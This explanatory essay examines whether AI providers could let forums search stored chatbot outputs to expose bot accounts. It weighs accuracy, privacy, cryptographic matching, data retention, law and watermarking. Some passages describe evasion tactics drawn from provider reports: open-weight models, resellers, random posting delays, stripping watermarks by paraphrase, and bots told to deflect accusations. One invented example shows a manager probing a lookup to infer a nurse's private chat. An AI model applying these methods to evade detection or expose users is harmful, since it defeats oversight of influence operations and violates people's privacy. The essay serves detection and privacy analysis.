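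If the forum also had 1,000 bot accounts, the rule would catch about 920 of them. Bots would make up 95% of the flagged accounts if there were 50 wrong flags, but only 9% if there were 9,300. To judge how far to trust a lookup, a forum therefore needs to know how unevenly the errors fall on its members as well as the average error rate.

A forum could reduce these errors by counting repeated text only once. It could also check members' posts from before ChatGPT existed. If one in five of a member's 2021 posts matches, those matches are accidental, and the member's later matches probably are too.

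Customer codes would also help here. Accidental matches should point to unrelated customers, while matches for someone who uses a chatbot should keep pointing to the same one. If a provider had a million customers who each generated the same amount of text, two accidental matches would have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a code. The chance is higher if a few large customers generate much of the text. Customer codes also wouldn't protect a member whose posts a troll had pasted into a chatbot, because those matches would all carry the troll's code. The dates would still clear her, since the chatbot's outputs would be later than her posts.

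### A script or a person who polishes everything

A lookup can't distinguish the member in Lisbon from the sourdough script by finding more matches. If a chatbot translated all 40 of her posts, all 40 matches are correct, and so are the matches for the script's posts.

A provider has other information that could help. It knows when it produced each text, whether the request came through the app or the API, and how much else the customer generated. If it keeps prompts, it also knows what the customer supplied. The Lisbon member's prompt would contain a Portuguese draft of her post, while the script's would contain little more than somebody else's question. The prompt is probably the best of these four kinds of evidence, but the provider would have to examine a private conversation to use it.

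Timing is less intrusive. A simple script posts within seconds of receiving an answer, while a person usually takes time to read it. In an invented example, 200 accounts on a forum match on nearly every post, and 180 of them belong to people and 20 to scripts. Banning all 200 would be wrong in 90% of cases. If 18 of the scripts and two of the people consistently posted within ten seconds of the output, banning only those 20 accounts would be wrong in 10% of cases. An operator who knew about the test could add a random delay, as the Zurich researchers did.

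API use is a weaker sign of automation because many translation and grammar apps send their users' text to a provider through the API. The provider's customer is then the company that makes the app. If 300 forum members used the same app, all their posts would carry one customer code and could look like the work of a single operator. A forum would need to know whether the code belonged to an app before acting on it.

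Bot operators can hide their message volume from a platform more easily than from the AI provider. Anthropic found a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people on them. In two weeks, these personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 real users. Each persona sent about 36 messages a day, which wouldn't seem strange for someone on a dating app. Together they sent about 117 a minute, far more than the studio's staff could have read, but only someone who could connect the personas would have seen that total.

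Platforms can contribute evidence such as shared devices and login addresses, but public account histories are much less conclusive. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh examined 51,129 comments from six knife subreddits to look for paid recommendations. The 49 accounts that mentioned brands most persistently wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions in threads where people asked what to buy, compared with 7.9% expected by chance. For one brand, they wrote 31%, compared with 8% expected.

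These accounts were no younger than those in a comparison group, and their posts covered just as many subreddits. Vijeh concludes that the data show concentration, but not whether an account belongs to a paid promoter or a devoted fan. Companies can also buy comments from older accounts. One seller charges $9.99 for a comment from an "aged" Reddit account and $699.99 for a hundred.

A lookup would add useful evidence if it returned the same customer code for several of those 49 accounts. The forum would learn very little from a lookup that found no matches, since a paid promoter can write a two-line comment about a knife without a chatbot.

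### Text that the records don't contain

Checking 40 posts makes up for random misses, but not for a gap in the provider's records. An account that uses an open-weight model has no matches, however many posts are checked.

Some large operations appear to use such models already. In the February report, OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. Weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, and investigators found matching posts online that didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models. According to the user's reports, the operation had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and teams in one province had tried the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm which models they had used.

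Neither model was the newest available, but writing short comments doesn't require the newest. Zhou and Zhan's fine-tuned model was small, yet ready-made detectors could hardly distinguish its disaster posts from human ones. Open-weight models are also getting better, in some cases by training on the output of closed ones. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which used Claude's output to help train its Qwen models, many of which are open-weight.

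Even so, operators who could use open-weight models don't always do so. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write comments criticising American technology policy. OpenAI noted the irony but couldn't say why the groups hadn't chosen a Chinese model. In both cases, OpenAI's records would have contained text for a lookup to find. Providers see only their own customers, so their reports can't show what share of bot accounts run on open-weight models.

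Resellers cause a different problem, because the provider has the text but associates it with the wrong customer. One Claude account that Anthropic investigated was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. With a customer code, they would have looked like one operator. One person in Bangladesh, who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, would have had 29 codes. A provider that worked out which accounts belonged together could give them a single code, but a forum would then rely on the provider's judgement as well as its records.

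People may not know which company's model they are using. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts to silently forward almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, and showed the customers Claude's answers. If a forum member posted one of those answers, Moonshot could truthfully say that Kimi hadn't written it. Anthropic would find a match, but under a fraudulent account that had nothing to do with the member.

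Operators also use several providers together. The dating apps used Claude to write the invented people's messages, and another company's model to suggest replies for the real workers mixed in with them to send. When one LLM rewords another's draft, only the second provider has an exact copy of the post. Different providers would also return different customer codes for the same operator.

Some outputs aren't in any provider's records because the provider never stored them. Some business customers have zero-data-retention arrangements, and Anthropic lists abuse of these arrangements among the ways state-linked researchers have evaded its controls. Such text could still carry a watermark, but the watermark wouldn't normally identify the customer.

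Finally, fake accounts post a lot of text that no LLM wrote. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign that used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting a supposed research institute, but 34 of 36 articles sampled from the institute's website were copies of other people's work. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that another Russian front organisation relied largely on original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

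Investigators can use behaviour to link accounts when the text doesn't connect them. One of the two groups in OpenAI's June report had links to X accounts that had posted nothing from OpenAI's models. Investigators connected them because the accounts reposted one another, quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours, had all opened in late 2025, and had few or no followers. X suspended them without OpenAI's help.

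### How providers find fake accounts now

Providers already expose networks of fake accounts, but they usually start from a suspicious customer rather than a suspicious post. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation that ran more than 100 bot accounts on X and Facebook for paying clients. The operation used Claude to write comments in each account's assigned character and language, and to choose whether the account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post.

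The Hacker News (2025) adds that the operator kept a structured file on each character and served at least four separate campaigns. Accounts were instructed to reply with humour or sarcasm if anyone accused them of being bots. The comments would have been a good test of customer codes, since they all came from one operator. A platform could not have looked up the likes and shares, because they contain no text.

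Anthropic found the operation with software that summarises large numbers of conversations and looks for patterns, and with classifiers that check requests and answers for signs of harm. OpenAI (2025) also says it focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. Other investigations began with a tip or something visible on the open web.

| Operation | What led the provider to it | Known reach |
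|---|---|---|
| More than 100 bot accounts on X and Facebook | Summaries and classifiers run on Claude conversations | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing went viral |
| About 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts, run by a French advertising agency | Investigations in the region, and near-identical articles that appeared within three minutes of each other | At least 8,913 articles, most with little visible engagement |
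| About 1,000 fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian voters | Anthropic's internal detection | No evidence of spread to real communities |
| Kenyan political tweets, written in batches of 50 | A tip from OpenAI | No real audience found |
| Pages posing as African news outlets | A lead from Meta | About 3,000 followers for one page, and articles on real news sites |

*The first four are Anthropic's cases and the last is OpenAI's.*

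The investigators then had to match a customer's outputs with public posts. A strict comparison of whole texts would have missed posts with small edits. OpenAI found published articles that were nearly identical to ChatGPT's versions, but somebody had removed the dashes, apparently to make them look less like AI writing.

This work complements what platforms can see, which is the posts but not the prompts behind them. A provider may notice an operation while its owner is still inventing the characters and writing the first posts. Anthropic says it can't see what happens after an operation goes live, so it relies on public research and data from other companies to find out.

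Providers share some of what they learn. Anthropic published a sample of the website addresses and X accounts in the French agency's network, along with a technical identifier that tied the sites to one operator. It passed information about the Bangladeshi operation to the platforms that carried the videos, and details of the dating apps to Apple, Google and other AI companies. OpenAI gave information to the authorities about two operations it exposed in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

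In most of these cases, the provider investigated first and then chose what to share. The case that began with a lead from Meta is closer to a lookup, because Meta's suspicion prompted OpenAI to examine its own customers. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account, and Meta banned the Facebook pages. Such cooperation can work for a few large investigations a year, but a volunteer moderator with one suspicious account and 40 posts has no comparable way to ask a provider to check.

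Both companies rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. Category one covers activity confined to one community on one platform. The Kenyan tweets and the Chinese comments about American technology were in category one, and the French and Malaysian networks were in category two. The highest rating was a five, for the Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October, but its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign material.

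How many people saw a post seems to have depended more on the account than on the wording. Of the six tweets from the Rybar batch, one posted by an account with over 600,000 followers had more than 150,000 views, while another posted by an account with 827 followers had 57.

An operation with a low rating may still have succeeded. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that try to go viral, but not those that can succeed without wide exposure, such as the operation in Anthropic's 2025 case, which aimed for long-term contact with real users. On a forum, a product recommendation may need to persuade only the person who asked.

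The reports also contain little information about how many networks escape notice. Anthropic chose its cases because they were unusual, and it stopped some of them before they could build an audience, which partly explains the low figures. Neither company reports how often its matches between customers' output and public posts were wrong. A forum would need to know this before relying on a lookup.

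## What would a lookup reveal about chatbot users?

A provider has to search private conversations to answer a forum's question, and most of those conversations are with people who have never run a bot account. For example, a nurse might ask a chatbot to word an anonymous post for a forum of health workers. The chatbot suggests, "I was diagnosed with epilepsy in March but have not told my manager because he forced out two sick colleagues." The nurse changes "epilepsy" to "something" before posting because people from her hospital read the forum, but the provider's copy still contains the word "epilepsy".

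### Testing guesses about a private chat

The nurse's manager reads the post and suspects that one of his staff wrote it. If he has access to the lookup, he can submit the post and learn that a chatbot worded it. That would be a minor embarrassment on most forums, but he can also use the lookup to test guesses about the missing word.

Suppose the lookup uses the word-overlap score from Krishna and colleagues' tests and reports a match above 0.8. The published post matches because it shares 19 of its 20 words with the saved text. It would still match with any illness in place of "something", so the manager learns nothing by trying different illnesses. But he can lower the score toward the threshold by replacing "two sick colleagues" with three nonsense words.

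| Text submitted | Words shared | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published post | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | Match |
| With "diabetes" and three nonsense words | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | No match |
| With "epilepsy" and three nonsense words | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | Match |

*An invented example.*

He can now try one illness per query until the lookup reports a match. This also works on longer posts, but he would need to spoil more words.

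A lookup allows a form of membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record is in a private dataset. The term is best known from research on machine-learning models, where an attacker looks for indirect signs that somebody's data was used in training. A lookup would let the attacker check the records directly. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that a lookup could expose private details from a prompt if the chatbot repeated them in its answer.

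The manager's test works only because the nurse published nearly all of the text. Without that text, he couldn't find out whether she had ever discussed epilepsy with a chatbot, because he would have to guess a whole passage almost word for word. A lookup that compared meanings would need a less exact guess, but it would also match other patients' chats, so a match would be weaker evidence about her.

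He also can't tell from a yes-or-no answer which employee wrote the post. If the lookup returned a customer code instead, he could submit an email the nurse had written with the same chatbot and see whether the codes matched.

### What the provider learns

With every query, the provider learns which post a forum suspects. If the post matches, the provider can also see whose conversation the text came from. The nurse never told the provider her forum name, but the provider can now connect it to her customer account, which may include her real name and payment details. It can do this even if the forum receives only a "yes".

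A provider could already search public forums for its own outputs, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's investigators do when they suspect a customer of running fake accounts. A lookup would make it routine to link posts to customers, including ordinary ones. It would also send the provider a lot of text from people who don't use its chatbot. If a forum checked all its posts and 5% were machine-written, 95% of what it sent would be human writing. This matters most for private groups, whose posts the provider couldn't otherwise read.

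In one lawsuit, OpenAI has already searched for customers on behalf of outsiders. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) records that the company looked for accounts associated with almost 90 websites that news publishers had named. It agreed to preserve those accounts' outputs, wherever the customers were. Most of the websites were news sites, but they also included the social network Parler. OpenAI presumably searched account details such as email addresses rather than the text of conversations.

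People may also have to read the chats to settle disputed matches, and some users already object to this kind of review. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action that accuses OpenAI of letting outside companies review conversations without users' consent.

### How well the proposed safeguards work

Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting the lookup to trusted users such as teachers. This would keep out most strangers, including the nurse's manager, unless he moderated the forum. Volunteer moderators are harder to vet than teachers because many use pseudonyms. A platform could instead have a small team of its own staff submit the queries, although moderators would then have to wait for an answer.

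If the lookup answers only yes or no, the manager can't see the similarity score, which would have shown him at once that "epilepsy" fitted better than "diabetes". Without the score, he needs the nonsense words and a few more queries to learn this. Leaving out the date also protects the nurse a little, though a member framed by a troll would need the date.

Rate limits slow down large searches. Suppose the nurse had also removed her hospital's name, and there were 20 plausible illnesses and 40 hospitals. The manager could test the illnesses first and then the hospitals, which would take at most 60 queries, compared with up to 800 if he tested every combination. A forum that checks 10,000 posts a day needs a far higher limit than 60, and that limit would also allow the manager's search. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting queries from each internet address, but the manager could use several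 addresses.

They also suggest that providers check earlier queries for signs that someone is repeatedly adjusting a text. They had in mind people trying to evade detection, but the manager's queries would look similar, since each differs from the last by one word. This check would probably stop him more effectively than a simple limit. However, the provider would have to keep a record of what forums asked, including the posts they suspected.

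Another suggestion is to discourage users from entering sensitive information. That can prevent accidents, such as pasting in a full medical report when one sentence would do. But the nurse needs help writing about an illness and can't easily get that help without mentioning the illness.

Scrubbing means removing private details from the saved text. If the provider replaces "epilepsy" with a general marker for a medical condition, every illness the manager tries gets the same score. But software may miss a description like "the only night nurse on the burns ward", which would identify her to anyone at the hospital. OpenAI's lawyers seem aware of such limits. When OpenAI (2025) objected to handing over de-identified chats in the publishers' lawsuit, its brief cited Paul Ohm's law review article on the "surprising failure of anonymization".

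In that lawsuit, according to a motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in a sample of 20 million conversations, or roughly a thousand per conversation. The judge called the result unusable, and OpenAI later supplied a version with fewer redactions. A lookup could work on more heavily scrubbed text than a lawyer looking for evidence could use, because nobody has to understand the saved text, but each missing word makes a match less reliable.

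### Adding noise to the answers

The last safeguard Krishna and colleagues list is differential privacy, which adds random error to answers so that they reveal little about any one record. Its strength depends on a number, $\varepsilon$, because no answer may be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with a particular record in the database as without it.

If a post matches only one saved output, this limits the lookup's accuracy directly. With $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false positive rate,

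$$d \le e^{\varepsilon} f$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$, which is fairly strong privacy protection, a lookup with a false positive rate of 1% could catch at most 2.7% of machine-written posts. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate would require an $\varepsilon$ of at least 4.5. A match could then multiply the odds that a certain text was in the records by 90. If the manager had thought the chance was 5%, a match could raise it to 83%.

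Better engineering can't remove this conflict, because differential privacy hides whether a particular text is in the records, which is what a moderator wants to know. It works much better for totals. Suppose a forum asks how many of last month's 10,000 posts matched, and each saved output can match only one post. The provider could add or subtract a random number, typically one or two, and still give a useful answer at $\varepsilon = 1$. A forum or researcher could use such totals to measure how common chatbot posts are, but not to judge the nurse's post.

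### Consent and removal in a public index

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal to put free chatbots' records in search engines needs different safeguards because anyone could read the records. The nurse's manager could search for a sentence from her post and open the chatbot's side of the conversation, which might include follow-up answers about medication or employment law.

According to the memo, removing personal details might not be enough, because readers could still identify the user by reading a chatbot's answers together and inferring the prompts. It suggests deleting precise locations, such as a neighbourhood but not a state, and showing the answers in random order. Neither change would help much if one answer contained an entire post that colleagues had already seen.

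Users could ask for a record's removal by showing a privacy concern, much as they can with search engines. But the nurse would first have to find out that the record existed, and her manager might have read it by then. Asking for consent in advance would protect her better, and the memo considers both an opt-in and an opt-out. Under an opt-out, the records would include people who had never noticed the setting, and bot operators would have a strong reason to opt out.

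### Matching texts without showing them

Cryptography can hide a forum's queries from the provider. Exchanging ordinary hashes, which match only for identical texts, is the simplest method, but it would let one side test guesses about the other's texts. The forum could send the hash of a suspicious post for the provider to compare with the hashes of its outputs. Because most forum posts are public, the provider could hash those too and find the one that matched. If the provider instead gave the forum the hashes of all its outputs, people at the forum could use their own computers to test as many guesses as they liked about what the chatbot had written.

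Private set intersection solves the first problem. It lets two parties compare lists so that one learns which items they share, but neither sees the rest of the other's list. In a toy example, the forum has two posts with hashes 4 and 9, and the provider has two outputs with hashes 4 and 7. The forum chooses a secret exponent, 3, and the provider chooses 5. After each calculation, they keep only the remainder after dividing by 23.

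1. The forum raises its hashes to the power 3 and sends the results, 18 and 16.
2. The provider raises those to the power 5 and returns 3 and 6. It also raises its own hashes to the power 5 and sends 12 and 17.
3. The forum raises 12 and 17 to the power 3 and gets 3 and 14.

The number 3 appears on both final lists, so the forum knows that its first post matches an output. This works because the order of the exponents doesn't matter: $(4^3)^5 = (4^5)^3$. Real systems use numbers so large that the provider can't do the equivalent of working back from 18 to 4. The provider learns how many posts the forum asked about, but not which ones or whether any matched, so it can't connect the nurse's forum name to her customer account.

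Finding exact copies is fast. *Fuzzy Private Set Intersection with Large Hyperballs* (van Baarsen and Pu, 2024) cites a protocol that compares two sets of about a million items in 0.37 seconds. If the time grew in proportion to the number of items, 2 billion outputs would take about 12 minutes.

Edited posts are much harder to match. Even with the waterlog's similarity-preserving fingerprints, two versions of a text may differ in about 100 of 1,024 bits. To find such pairs by exact matching, the forum would have to submit every possible variation of its fingerprint. Allowing for just three changed bits requires 179 million variations per post.

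Fuzzy private set intersection (PSI) is meant to find items that are close rather than identical. According to van Baarsen and Pu, earlier methods had drawbacks such as needing computationally heavy general-purpose cryptography or leaking details of one side's data. Blass and Noubir's *Assumption-Free Fuzzy PSI via Predicate Encryption* (2026) presents a protocol that finds all pairs of items that differ by at most a chosen number of bits. The amount of data the two sides exchange grows only in proportion to the size of their lists.

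Their main idea is to turn the comparison into an inner product, which means multiplying two lists position by position and adding up the results. One way to do this is to write each 1 as +1 and each 0 as −1. For two fingerprints of $L$ bits that differ in $h$ places,

$$\text{inner product} = L - 2h$$

Two 1,024-bit fingerprints that differ in 102 places have an inner product of 820. The parties can therefore test for similarity by checking whether the hidden result is at least 820. This method suits the waterlog's fingerprints well, but no one seems to have published a test of it at anything near the scale of a provider's billions of outputs.

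A method that takes less computation is to cut each text into overlapping chunks and hash each chunk separately. Bhayani's *Bloom Filter Emerged as Key Evidence in OpenAI Copyright Dispute* describes chunks of 5 to 10 words that start one word apart. The nurse's 20-word text has 16 five-word chunks. Replacing "epilepsy" changes five of them, but ordinary private set intersection can still match the other 11. A thoroughly reworded post might share no chunks with the original.

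Both methods protect the nurse from the provider better than from her manager. With chunks, the manager would see 16 matches instead of 11 as soon as he tried the right illness. The provider couldn't intervene, because it could no longer see that somebody was resubmitting the same text with one word changed each time. It could still limit the number of comparisons, but it would have to trust the forum to vet its own moderators.

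### How long the records last

A lookup can reveal only the records a provider still has. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* give the retention rules for consumer accounts. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* covers its business customers, and OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) includes its retention periods for the API.

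| Service | Normal retention |
|---|---|
| Saved ChatGPT chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Temporary ChatGPT chats | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API | 30 days in the company's logs |
| Claude chats on consumer plans | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days |
| API with zero data retention | Not stored |

Both companies make exceptions, for instance when the law requires them to keep data. OpenAI may also keep a deleted chat that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Anthropic (2025) extended retention to five years for consumers who allow it to train models on their chats.

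Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required data retention for its Mythos-class models and for future models of similar capability that it designates, even for customers with zero data retention. These customers must turn on retention in the workspaces where they use these models, but can leave it off elsewhere.

Under these rules, ordinary users' chats would stay searchable for longer than bot operators' output. The sourdough script uses the API, so the provider would normally delete its replies from the logs after a month. The nurse's chat could remain for years if she used the ordinary app and didn't delete it.

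### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can override these periods. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence that it reproduced their work. On May 13, 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

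The order covered consumer accounts, the Team plan and most API customers, including chats that users had deleted. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero retention. OpenAI appealed, calling the order an overreach that conflicted with the company's promises to users. A few users tried to intervene, but the court refused because they weren't parties to the case.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement. The company still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The news publishers suing OpenAI allege that it never fully complied. They say it had to replace more than a million conversations in a planned sample because it had deleted the originals while the order was in force.

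The dispute over that sample affected users more directly because it concerned giving their chats to someone else. The publishers say they first asked for 120 million conversations, while OpenAI says they asked for 1.4 billion. The parties later agreed on 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats. OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the publishers' claims, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant chats.

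The court ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million anyway, with identifying details removed. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on January 5, 2026, and rejected the argument that it would invade users' privacy, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company complied, under controls meant to stop the publishers from copying irrelevant material, and that Anthropic had been willing to produce five million conversations in another case. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in March to produce another 88 million logs.

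In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI warned the court that anyone who sued an AI company could now demand tens of millions of chats. It pointed out that courts don't let people who sue Google search through millions of strangers' Gmail accounts. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, criticized OpenAI in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, arguing that a company that cared about privacy wouldn't have collected all this data. Both arguments count against a lookup that requires providers to keep more data, because courts could then order them to hand over more.

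The parties also disagree about how searchable the records are. An OpenAI engineer swore in May 2025 that the company had no way to search a large set of logs for particular content, and that a fuzzy search would be expensive to build and run. The publishers say this was false, alleging that OpenAI keeps recent outputs in searchable "30-day tables" and had already searched its API logs for examples from the *Times* complaint. Much of the testimony they rely on is redacted, and being able to search a month of recent logs wouldn't mean OpenAI could run a fuzzy search of all of them. The copyright case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

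The nurse has more to fear from a request aimed at her than from a de-identified sample of millions. If her hospital sued over the post, its lawyers might get only a throwaway email address from the forum. If the provider kept a searchable archive, they could ask a court to make it find the text and name the customer. Police investigating an anonymous threat could seek the same information, and many people would want them to have it.

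### Could a provider refuse to delete a chat?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. A spammer could use this right to remove the evidence before a forum checked it. Krishna and colleagues therefore argue that detecting AI-generated text justifies temporarily overriding deletion requests. They rely on three of the law's exceptions: freedom of expression and information, legal claims, and, possibly in future, a legal obligation.

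Each of these exceptions in Article 17 applies only as far as keeping the data is *necessary* for its purpose. Freedom of expression looks like the weakest basis for keeping it. Readers have an interest in knowing whether a chatbot wrote a post, but protecting that interest doesn't seem to require storing everyone's private chats against their wishes. The nurse's own freedom of expression is a reason against keeping the data, since she might not have written the post if she had expected somebody to trace it.

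The exception for legal claims fits a dispute that exists or is clearly coming, such as a lawsuit over a particular defamatory post. A moderator's decision to remove a comment isn't normally a legal claim. Keeping all chats in case one of them becomes evidence would require a very broad reading of the exception.

A legal obligation would be the most solid basis, but under the GDPR, the obligation must come from EU law or the law of a member state, so an American court order isn't enough by itself. The agreement that ended the preservation order gives no reason for leaving out European data, but a conflict with European privacy law is the obvious explanation.

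Krishna and colleagues point out that OpenAI already kept deleted chats for 30 days to monitor abuse. This is weak support for keeping them longer, because the GDPR generally gives companies up to a month to respond to a deletion request. The nurse's chat also reveals something about her health, and the law sets stricter conditions for using health data.

A provider would have a stronger argument in individual cases. Under Article 17, a person who objects to the use of their data can have it erased unless the company has overriding legitimate grounds to keep it. A provider could plausibly claim such grounds for a customer it was investigating for running 50 fake accounts, but would struggle to claim them for the nurse.

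The provider could also delete her chat and keep only a fingerprint of it, with no link to her account. It then couldn't name her later, but the fingerprint might count as personal data too, because someone could still use it to confirm a guess about her illness.

A lookup would avoid most of the legal conflict if it searched only records the provider would have kept anyway. A forum that checks new posts as they appear needs records from only the past few hours or days. The nurse could still delete her chat and expect it to be gone within about a month. A spammer could delete chats too, but the forum would already have checked the posts by then.

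## Would providers offer lookups, and does any law require them?

No major AI provider is known to let forums search its stored outputs. The nearest precedent is a text watermark that OpenAI had ready by about 2023 but didn't release. Most of OpenAI's reasons for withholding it would also apply to a lookup.

### The watermark OpenAI held back

*The Wall Street Journal* revealed the project in August 2024, citing internal documents and people who knew about it. According to passages reprinted in Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024), OpenAI's staff had been debating the tool for about two years. It had been ready for about a year, and one source told the paper that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button."

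The watermark was 99.9% effective, according to the internal documents cited in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*, but that figure means little without a text length and a false positive rate. OpenAI's newer watermark, textGrain, did less well in the company's own tests. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the checker caught about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology. Replacing a tenth of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, according to 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a Chinese newspaper article based on an interview with textGrain's first author. The two watermarks may work differently, but the 99.9% figure was probably for long, unedited text.

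In an April 2023 survey commissioned by OpenAI, people worldwide favoured an AI detection tool by four to one, according to the *Journal* (quoted in Willison, 2024). In a second survey that month, 69% of ChatGPT users expected such a tool to cause false accusations of cheating, and almost 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

Secondhand accounts of that last result differ. Digital Trends says 30% of users would drop ChatGPT for another model, not just use it less. OODA Loop's *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* reproduces a passage that describes the respondents as loyal users, so casual users may have felt differently. People also don't always do what they say they would in surveys. Still, a company competing for users would take even a third of that loss seriously.

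OpenAI gave its public reasons in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It said the watermark was highly accurate and held up against local changes, including paraphrasing, but that translation or rewording by another LLM could remove it. A user could also remove it by asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words, then deleting the characters. This would defeat any watermark that picks each word according to the few tokens before it, because deleting the characters changes those tokens.

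The company also feared that a watermark would stigmatise non-native English speakers who use a chatbot as a writing aid. It put images, audio and video first because it considered them riskier.

Ease of removal doesn't fully explain the decision. A watermark that a determined spammer can remove would still catch most students and forum members who casually paste in an answer. They are ordinary ChatGPT customers, so OpenAI's concerns about fairness and losing users were partly about the same people.

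European law then prompted OpenAI to announce text marking in October 2026 for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, but Rijo notes that the company's documents don't explain which output is eligible. OpenAI declined to make the mark a worldwide default. Its checker reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and only researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves case by case can use it.

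By contrast, anyone can check whether an image or audio clip came from OpenAI. The company opened a public tool for images in May 2026 and added audio and an API in July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). So OpenAI is willing to let the public check its output, but it says it hasn't done the same for text because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

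### Why going first costs customers

The survey question about a rival describes a first-mover problem. A provider that makes its text traceable may lose customers to one that doesn't, and forums benefit little until most providers do the same.

Suppose two providers, A and B, compete for the same customers. If only one offers a lookup, it loses 10 customers to the other. A provider that offers a lookup also gains a benefit, such as goodwill or fewer spammers, that it values as much as 4 customers.

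| | B offers a lookup | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A offers a lookup** | A gains 4 | A loses 6 |
| **A doesn't** | A gains 10 | No change |

*An invented example, in customers or their equivalent.*

Provider A is better off not offering a lookup whatever provider B does, and the same is true for B. So neither offers one, although both would be better off if both did. A provider would offer a lookup anyway if the benefit were worth more than the customers it would lose, so a lot depends on how many would leave.

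For the forum, the share of machine-written posts that lookups find is

$$\sum_i s_i d_i$$

where $s_i$ is provider $i$'s share of the machine-written posts and $d_i$ is the detection rate of its lookup. If one provider with a 40% share offers a lookup that finds 80% of its text, the forum can identify 32% of machine-written posts. If a quarter of that provider's text then moves to competitors, the figure drops to 24%. The people who move are likely to be the ones with most to hide. With three providers that together account for 90% of the posts, the same detection rate would give 72%.

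Anthropic's decision to mark Claude's text worldwide is the closest thing to a test of whether customers leave. The technology blog Daring Fireball responded angrily in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). Its main complaint is that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so Claude should choose each word only because it is the best one. The article also objects that the mark affects private chats nobody else will read, and that people who have Claude proofread their writing risk a false accusation.

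The complaint about quality is weaker than it sounds, because chatbots already choose among plausible words at random and this type of watermark only replaces the source of the randomness. Uuk (2026), in *The Watermarking Era*, notes that experts rejected the claim that watermarks degrade AI writing. OpenAI found no meaningful drop in its Astra model's benchmark results with textGrain on. The blog has a point that counting thumbs-up ratings, as Google did, is a blunt way to measure the quality of prose. But customers can leave over the complaint even if it is wrong.

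According to the same article, no other provider had announced that it would mark all its text outside the EU. Google was already marking replies in the Gemini app, though, with no obvious sign that users left because of it. That may be because Google has no public checker for text, so the mark has few consequences. Nobody has published figures on how many customers Anthropic lost, if any. Anthropic says it is still evaluating other ways to apply the mark by region, so it may not keep marking all its text outside the EU.

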